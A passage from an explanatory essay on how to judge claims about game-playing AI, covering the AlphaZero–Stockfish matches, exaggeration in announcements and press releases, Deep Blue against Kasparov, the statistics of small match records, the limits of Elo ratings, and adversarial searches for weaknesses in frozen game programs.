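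Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish did not have its usual opening book, a library of prepared first moves. He thought AlphaZero would still have won, but by a smaller margin.

Some of the criticism was exaggerated too. Nakamura said that AlphaZero was basically using Google's supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. The supercomputer comparison was roughly true of AlphaZero's training, but AlphaZero played the match on a single machine. Stockfish's computer examined 70 million positions a second, far more than a laptop could. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) gives Stockfish's memory in the first match as 32 megabytes, but the 2017 paper gives one gigabyte. A year earlier, ChessBase had erred in AlphaZero's favour by calling its opponent the "latest and greatest" version of Stockfish.

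Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the fuller results in *Science* in December 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reported a new match under conditions that dealt with most of the complaints. Some of the details below come from Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018).

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
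| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Lead in Elo points | about 100 | about 50 |
| Time allowed | One minute per move | Three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's memory for analysed positions | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| Endgame tables for Stockfish | No | Yes |

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games to 84%. AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. ChessBase called the two results roughly the same and gave the 2018 lead as 104 Elo points, but AlphaZero's score of 57% corresponds to a lead of about 52.

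AlphaZero was still clearly better, with 155 wins to 6. In further matches, it beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, though Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White when using the book. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with only a tenth of Stockfish's time.

AlphaZero's win with a tenth of Stockfish's time helps with the complaint about hardware, which nobody could fully settle because the two programs need different kinds of chips. Cutting a program's time to a tenth has about the same effect as running it on a machine a tenth as fast, so hardware alone would explain the win only if it gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage. When Stockfish had 30 times as much time as AlphaZero, Stockfish came out ahead.

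The main claim in the 2017 paper, that AlphaZero could beat a world-champion chess program, held up well. But the 2018 evidence does not support the claims that it learned the rules in four hours or mastered all chess knowledge.

### How much of the exaggeration starts with the researchers?

DeepMind declined to comment on the 2017 match while journals were reviewing the paper, so journalists had only the paper to work from. They made the mistake about the rules themselves, but the paper's title already contained the word "mastering".

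AI researchers have complained about this kind of naming for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", the hopeful names that programmers give to parts of their programs. He argued that someone who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what they need to show. He suggested calling it G0034 instead, then seeing whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understands anything.

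Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt made a similar complaint about machine learning papers in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They objected to technical terms that suggest human abilities and to loose claims of "human-level" performance. One example was a program that its makers called "dermatologist-level" at classifying skin cancer, although a dermatologist's job involves much more than sorting pictures. They added that once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later authors confuse readers whether they keep the word or replace it. This has happened to "solved", as the argument over Go in 2023 showed.

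McDermott was writing about program parts, but his test works for titles too. Without the word "mastering", the chess result becomes "beating Stockfish 8 by 64 points to 36 at one minute per move". A title cannot include every condition, and most people would accept that a program this strong has mastered chess in the everyday sense. But DeepMind also used the word for DeepNash, which was not better than the best Stratego players, so a reader who sees only the titles cannot tell the two cases apart.

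Announcements can also drop conditions. In its 2018 announcement of AlphaZero, DeepMind wrote that the program had become "the strongest player in history" at chess, shogi and Go. The evidence for Go was that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program. But the version of AlphaGo Zero in that match had trained for 700,000 steps, and DeepMind eventually trained the program for 3.1 million, according to an endnote in the *Science* paper. The announcement doesn't mention this. The paper reports no match against the longer-trained version, so the results don't show that AlphaZero was stronger than that version, though it may well have been.

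The reported training time for Go also changed. According to the 2017 paper, AlphaZero overtook the program that beat Lee Sedol after eight hours of training, but the 2018 paper gave 30 hours. Before the 2018 paper came out, the World Economic Forum had told its readers that AlphaZero needed eight hours to master the game.

### What research on press releases has found

No study appears to have measured how much news about game-playing AI exaggerates the research, but there is good evidence from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the research papers behind them and 668 news stories. It looked for claims in the press releases and the news that went further than the paper.

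| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the press release did | News stories that had it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented more strongly as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals or cells applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these figures, roughly three-quarters of the exaggerated stories followed a press release with the same kind of exaggeration. Journalists added the rest themselves.

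Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attract more news coverage, though universities may exaggerate because they expect them to. Press releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story 59% of the time, compared with 52% for those without it. The gap was also about seven percentage points for the other two types of exaggeration. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a small real effect is possible. Press releases that included a caveat about cause and effect got at least as much coverage as those without one.

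The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may have independently made the same mistake about some findings. The researchers also used the published papers as their baseline, so they did not count any exaggeration in the papers themselves. A study of AI claims that used the same baseline would miss any exaggeration in the papers' titles.

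The comparison with AI has other limits. A company such as DeepMind writes both the paper and the announcement, and has a commercial interest in how they are received. It is easier to check whether a news story presented a correlation as a cause than whether a program has "mastered" a game. The study is therefore a reason to check the announcement before blaming the reporter, but it does not estimate how often AI companies exaggerate.

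Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that causal overstatements in press releases became less common after the research on health news. The timing does not prove that the research caused the decline.

### How a claim becomes common knowledge

Surveys and introductions reach people who will never read the original papers, and they often use one verb for very different results. Robbins, in *The Games AIs Play*, a working paper for business scholars, writes that AI programs have "conquered" chess, shogi, Go and Stratego. In the first three, programs had convincingly beaten the best humans in normal play. The claim about Stratego was too strong if it was based on DeepNash, and became reasonable only with Ataraxos. A reader in 2026 could therefore find the list accurate even if Robbins had the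 wrong program in mind.

Even researchers who criticise such claims make this kind of mistake. The Atari paper by Toromanoff and colleagues objects to claims of superhuman play, but the same passage gives three examples of programs that had played "human world champions": AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, OpenAI Five, and AlphaStar against MaNa. The first two are right, since Lee had won many international titles and OpenAI Five's opponents, OG, were the reigning Dota 2 champions. But MaNa, though a leading Protoss player, was not a world champion; Serral had won the StarCraft II world championship the month before MaNa's match.

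The mistake doesn't weaken the paper's argument about Atari, which is probably why it stayed in. Authors check the claims their paper depends on more carefully than the examples in the background section. But someone looking for evidence that AI had beaten StarCraft champions could now cite the paper.

A citation can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2019 AlphaStar paper as one of many examples of superhuman performance "as measured against top professionals", but that paper claimed Grandmaster level, not superhuman play. A page later, *AI Finds A Way* describes the result more accurately, saying that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five "demonstrated proficiency" at their games.

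Eventually people repeat the claim without citing a source, as happened with the 1962 checkers win. Leaving out a condition can also make a human's win sound more impressive, as when reports of Shin Jin-seo's win over KataGo didn't mention his two-stone handicap.

Repeating a claim does not always inflate it. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as "slightly" stronger than AlphaGo Zero, which fits its 61% win rate against that program much better than "the strongest player in history" does.

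### When has AI reached a milestone?

Loose claims also make it hard for people who forecast AI progress to tell when a predicted event has happened. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, had to decide when Go programs overtook the best humans. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May 2017, but she noted that this did not show it was better overall. She instead used a newer version, which by October could beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. She reasoned that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one should win more than half.

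The May version very probably met that condition, since a player with an 11% chance in each game would win three in a row only about one time in 750. The weaker step is assuming that an advantage over another program carries over to humans. That assumption can be badly wrong, as shown by the program that beats KataGo with the ring attack but loses to novices. Still, 2017 is a reasonable date for ordinary matches.

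Predictions about future milestones are harder to settle. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, and published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Several of the milestones they asked about involved games:

| Milestone | Closest result by 2020 | Had AI reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, given video of the screen | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level | No. It was below the best players and read a list of units instead of the screen |
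| Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, without game-specific knowledge | Agent57 beat one tester's scores on 57 games | Only if one tester and the standard 57 games are enough |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker | Unclear, because Pluribus did not play a tournament |
| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | AlphaZero trained on 21 million games | No |

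Someone relying on headlines could easily have marked all four milestones as reached. The Go milestone is the easiest to judge because its wording limits the number of training games. The Atari milestone is harder to judge because "all Atari games" could mean the 57 that researchers normally use or the hundreds released for the console.

The forecasting site Metaculus was more specific in a question about when "weakly general" AI would arrive. One condition is that the system must learn Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The 2018 headline that the game had been "solved" leaves out how many hours of play the program needed, so readers can't use it to judge whether that condition was met.

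## How can a reader judge a claim?

Someone reading a headline has the same problem as a forecaster deciding whether AI has reached a milestone, and usually less time to check. The wording is a good place to start, because four of the most common phrases need quite different evidence:

| Phrase | Least evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| "Solved" | A proof of the starting position's value and a strategy that secures it, for the exact rules and board size named. In a hidden-information game, a calculated exploitability close to zero |
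| "Superhuman" | A record against the best human players, under stated match conditions, that an equal player would be very unlikely to reach by luck |
| "Human-level" | Results that match a named group of people, such as beginners or professionals, who did the same task under the same conditions |
| "Beat the game" | One complete playthrough, with a list of the help the program had and of anything a person changed during the run |

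Winning matches, however many, cannot show that a game is "solved" in the strict sense. "Human-level" is the easiest claim to justify and the least informative, because nearly any score matches some human player's. In a game without an opponent, "superhuman" should mean scoring better than the best players usually do.

### Questions to ask

A "no" or a bad answer to one of these questions usually makes a claim narrower, not false:

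- Which rules did they play by? Look for a smaller board, a shorter list of characters, a handicap or a missing phase, such as the bidding in bridge.
- Who were the opponents? "Professional" can mean a world champion or anyone who uses the word about themselves.
- How many games did they play, and does the count include all of them?
- What speed and information did each side have? AlphaStar, for example, read a list of units instead of the screen and could give about forty precise commands in five seconds.
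- Could the humans prepare? They need to know that they are facing a program, see some of its earlier games and have a reason to look for weaknesses.
- Was the program frozen, and could anybody challenge it? OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, and members of the public still found a way to beat it within four days.
- Who did the measuring? A developer who picks the opponents, the rules and the day the test ends has many chances to help the program without cheating.

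The Generals.io program does well on most of these checks. Straka and colleagues used the same version throughout, released the replays and counted a loss caused by a failed connection on their side. The weekly standings came from the game's website.

### How much do a few games prove?

AlphaStar reportedly won four of five games against Serral in 2019. Suppose it had the same chance $p$ of winning each game. The exact 95% interval (also called the Clopper–Pearson interval) leaves out values of $p$ that would make the result too surprising. At the lower end, $p$ is so small that a player would win four or more games only 2.5% of the time:

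$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.025, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.28$$

At the upper end, $p$ is so large that a player would win four or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

$$1 - p^5 = 0.025, \quad \text{so } p \approx 0.99$$

Four wins in five are therefore compatible with a player who loses almost three-quarters of the time and with one who almost never loses. The same calculation for other records gives:

| Record | Wins | 95% interval for the true win rate |
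|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
| AlphaStar against Serral | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| AlphaStar against MaNa, December 2018 | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| Generals.io program against shimatetsu | 32 of 50 | 49% to 77% |
| October 2017 AlphaGo version against the May version | 89 of 100 | 81% to 94% |
| Generals.io program against Mithraaaa | 189 of 256 | 68% to 79% |

Six straight wins are enough to rule out an equal opponent by this standard, but a 5–0 win is not quite enough, because an equal player would win all five games one time in 32. The record against Mithraaaa easily rules out an equal opponent and is long enough to give the win rate to within about six percentage points. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many games, and measuring a win rate near 50% to within five points takes roughly 400.

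The result against shimatetsu is borderline. Straka and colleagues call it significant because they tested only whether the program was better, and an equally strong player would win 32 or more games about 3% of the time. The interval in the table allows for error in both directions and barely includes 50%.

These intervals account only for luck. They don't correct for Serral's unfamiliar equipment, and they assume that each game is a separate trial with the same odds, which is wrong if a player is learning or tiring. Straka and colleagues similarly describe their own ten first places in the weekly standings as one long record, not ten independent tests.

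Selective reporting can also mislead. If twenty teams each played five games against an opponent of equal strength, about four teams would win at least four games. Readers who heard only from those four would think they had seen strong evidence that the teams were better than their opponent.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a six-game match in New York. It won two games, lost one and drew three, for a score of 3.5 to 2.5. IBM's *Deep Blue*, an article on the company's website, calls this a "resounding victory". Deep Blue won two of the three decisive games, and a player equal to Kasparov would do at least that well half the time. The 95% confidence interval for its share of decisive games runs from 9% to 99%.

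Several of Kasparov's games against Deep Blue could easily have ended differently. He resigned the second in a position he could have drawn, missed a win in the fourth, and made a well-known opening mistake on move seven of the sixth. Soon afterwards, Schaeffer, who developed Chinook, and Plaat asked in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* whether the computer was now better than the best human. They answered, "No, at least not yet."

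They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, which is a weak argument because converting chances is part of playing well. Their stronger argument was that IBM had paid for a match with the champion instead of qualifying for one, so Deep Blue had not shown that it could beat the other top grandmasters. They thought the positional style of Anatoly Karpov, Kasparov's rival, might give it trouble.

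The conditions also favoured IBM. The Deep Blue team prepared in secret and hired a grandmaster to work on the program full-time, while Kasparov had to rely on general advice about playing computers. He said that advice worked only in the first game. IBM was both his opponent and the sponsor, so it paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity, and they noted that Kasparov had not objected to the same arrangement in 1996, when he won 4–2.

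Kasparov then asked for a ten-game rematch, an independent organiser and advance access to records of ten Deep Blue games. Ten games would still have been a small sample, but meeting the other two requests would have dealt with the main complaints about the conditions. IBM retired the machine without playing a rematch.

Later matches settled whether computers could outplay the best humans at chess. In 2002 and 2003 Kasparov and his successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew three matches against programs running on commercially available computers. Another such program beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, in the last major match of its kind. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw.

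The 1997 result was a sign that computers were overtaking the best humans. It did not show that Deep Blue had already done so, and the drawn matches five years later are a reason to doubt that it had. Kasparov said in 2016 that he had come to respect the Deep Blue team more and to think less of both his own play and the machine's.

### What a rating can hide

Researchers often report a rating instead of a list of results. In the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score $p$, and the formula works in both directions:

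$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}} \qquad\qquad d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Winning four of five games corresponds to an Elo lead of about 240 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 160 points behind to about 920 ahead. Winning 189 of 256 games corresponds to a lead of 180 points, with an interval of about 130 to 230.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a reader can't interpret a rating of 3,500 without knowing who else is on the scale. Researchers can tie the scale to perfect play in a few games, but not in chess or Go. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) does this for Hex on boards up to 9×9 by setting the rating of an existing program that plays perfectly to zero.

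Elo ratings also rest on the assumption that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample from DeepMind's tests, involving the older Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using the network that judges who is winning and the other the network that suggests moves.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first player | Win rate predicted from Elo ratings |
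|---|---|---|
| Judging version against move-suggesting version | 70% | 41% |
| Move-suggesting version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against judging version | 60% | 42% |

Each program beat one of the others and lost to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. The ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

When such cycles exist, a rating depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose players come in three types, rock, paper and scissors, and each wins 75% of its games against the type it normally beats. With one of each, all three get the same rating. Now suppose the pool has eight rocks, one paper and one scissors, and everyone plays everyone equally often. Paper's rating rises to about 130 points above the rocks and 260 above scissors. According to the ratings, paper should beat scissors 82% of the time, but it still loses 75% of their games.

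Elo ratings can mislead when players beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and more games would not correct this. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the ratings still settle around definite values, but that these values depend on how often each pair of players meets. A company that rates its new program mainly against its own older versions, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, may be filling the pool with similar players, which can skew the ratings.

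Elo ratings can rank a player above someone who beats him more often than not, even without a cycle. In an example like the one in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022), Ann beats Bob and Carl 55% of the time each, and Bob beats Carl 95% of the time. Bob gets the highest rating because he beats Carl so often. Whether Bob or Ann is "the best" depends on whether one cares about beating the field or beating the strongest rival.

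The weight that ratings give to recent games also matters. In the Elo system, a number called K sets this weight. In the Generals.io ratings, there was a 0.3% chance that another player was as strong as the program when K was 10, and a 25% chance when K was 40, based on the same games.

A program's average score over many games can be misleading, because it rises if the set includes several near-copies of a game that suits the program. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way of weighting the games so that such copies don't affect the result. When they applied it to Atari games in 2018, humans tied with the best programs.

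Ratings are still useful. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that real games combine differences in overall strength with cycles among players of similar strength. On their account, cycles are most common at middling strength, where the spinning top is widest, and rarer among the very best and very worst players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same pattern in games between people. A gap of several hundred points is therefore usually good evidence that the higher-rated player is stronger, at least among players who learned in similar ways. A gap of fifty points between unlike players is much weaker evidence, and the results of their games against each other are better evidence than their ratings.

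No single rating could describe the adversary that beats KataGo and loses to novices.

### Training an opponent to look for weaknesses

Training an opponent against a frozen program predates the attack on KataGo by Wang's team. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that works for almost any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker combines a neural network with tree search, and its winnings give a minimum for the frozen program's exploitability. The local best response test from poker also gives a minimum, but it relies on a hand-written rule.

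To check the method, Timbers and colleagues ran it where they could calculate the true answer. In two small games, the attacker won between 86% and nearly 100% of what a perfect opponent would have won. They also tried it in a simplified no-limit hold'em with four betting actions, against three very bad players:

| Frozen player | Learned attacker's share of the maximum | Local best response's share |
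|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99% |
| Plays at random | 99% | 65% |

Neither test is reliably better. The local best response does well against the player who always calls because its rule assumes that the opponent will call. The learned attacker had no such assumption built in, and it missed almost a third of the available winnings against one of the simplest strategies in poker.

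In Go, the attacker learned to beat an AlphaZero-style program that Timbers and colleagues had trained, however much the program searched. More search only made the attack take longer to find. The attacker won because of how dead stones were scored at the end of the game. Go players later refused to accept this kind of win against KataGo.

In chess, the attacker could beat a version of the program from early in training, but found nothing against versions trained at least twice as long. Those later versions may still have had serious weaknesses, because they were not especially strong. Even with search, the final program could beat the chess program Stockfish only up to its fifth difficulty level. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it began by playing at random and never won, so it had no successes to learn from. Wang's team avoided this problem with KataGo by first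 training their adversary against early, weak versions.

A successful attack is therefore strong evidence, while a failed one is weak evidence whose value depends on how hard the attacker tried. A report of a failed attack should give the amount of computing used and say whether the attacker ever won against an easier version. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. An exact calculation is far better where one is possible. For one small poker game, it took 30 millionths of a second, compared with 150 seconds for the learned attacker.

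### Is this an unfair standard?

One objection is that no human champion would pass such a test. Kasparov had weaknesses too, and someone who could play a copy of him millions of times would probably find a way to beat it regularly.

Exploitability alone is a poor test of whether a program is superhuman. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one very clever line is, by the strict definition, as exploitable as a player who always resigns. Such a weakness disproves a claim that a program is "perfect" or "unbeatable", but the program may still be better than every human.

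Letting people prepare for a program gives it a test that champions already face. Rivals study a champion's public games for months, but champions adapt too. Kasparov lost his first game against Deep Blue in 1996, looked for weaknesses in its play and won three of the next five. A frozen program keeps making the same mistake, so an opponent who finds a winning idea can use it again. Its developers can fix the mistake, but the earlier results then belong to a different program.

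The objection holds for attacks that only a computer can carry out, since nobody can run the equivalent test on a person. Such attacks matter for judging how reliable a program is, but they shouldn't count against the claim that it plays better than people. The ring attack on KataGo does count, because Pelrine used it without a computer's help.
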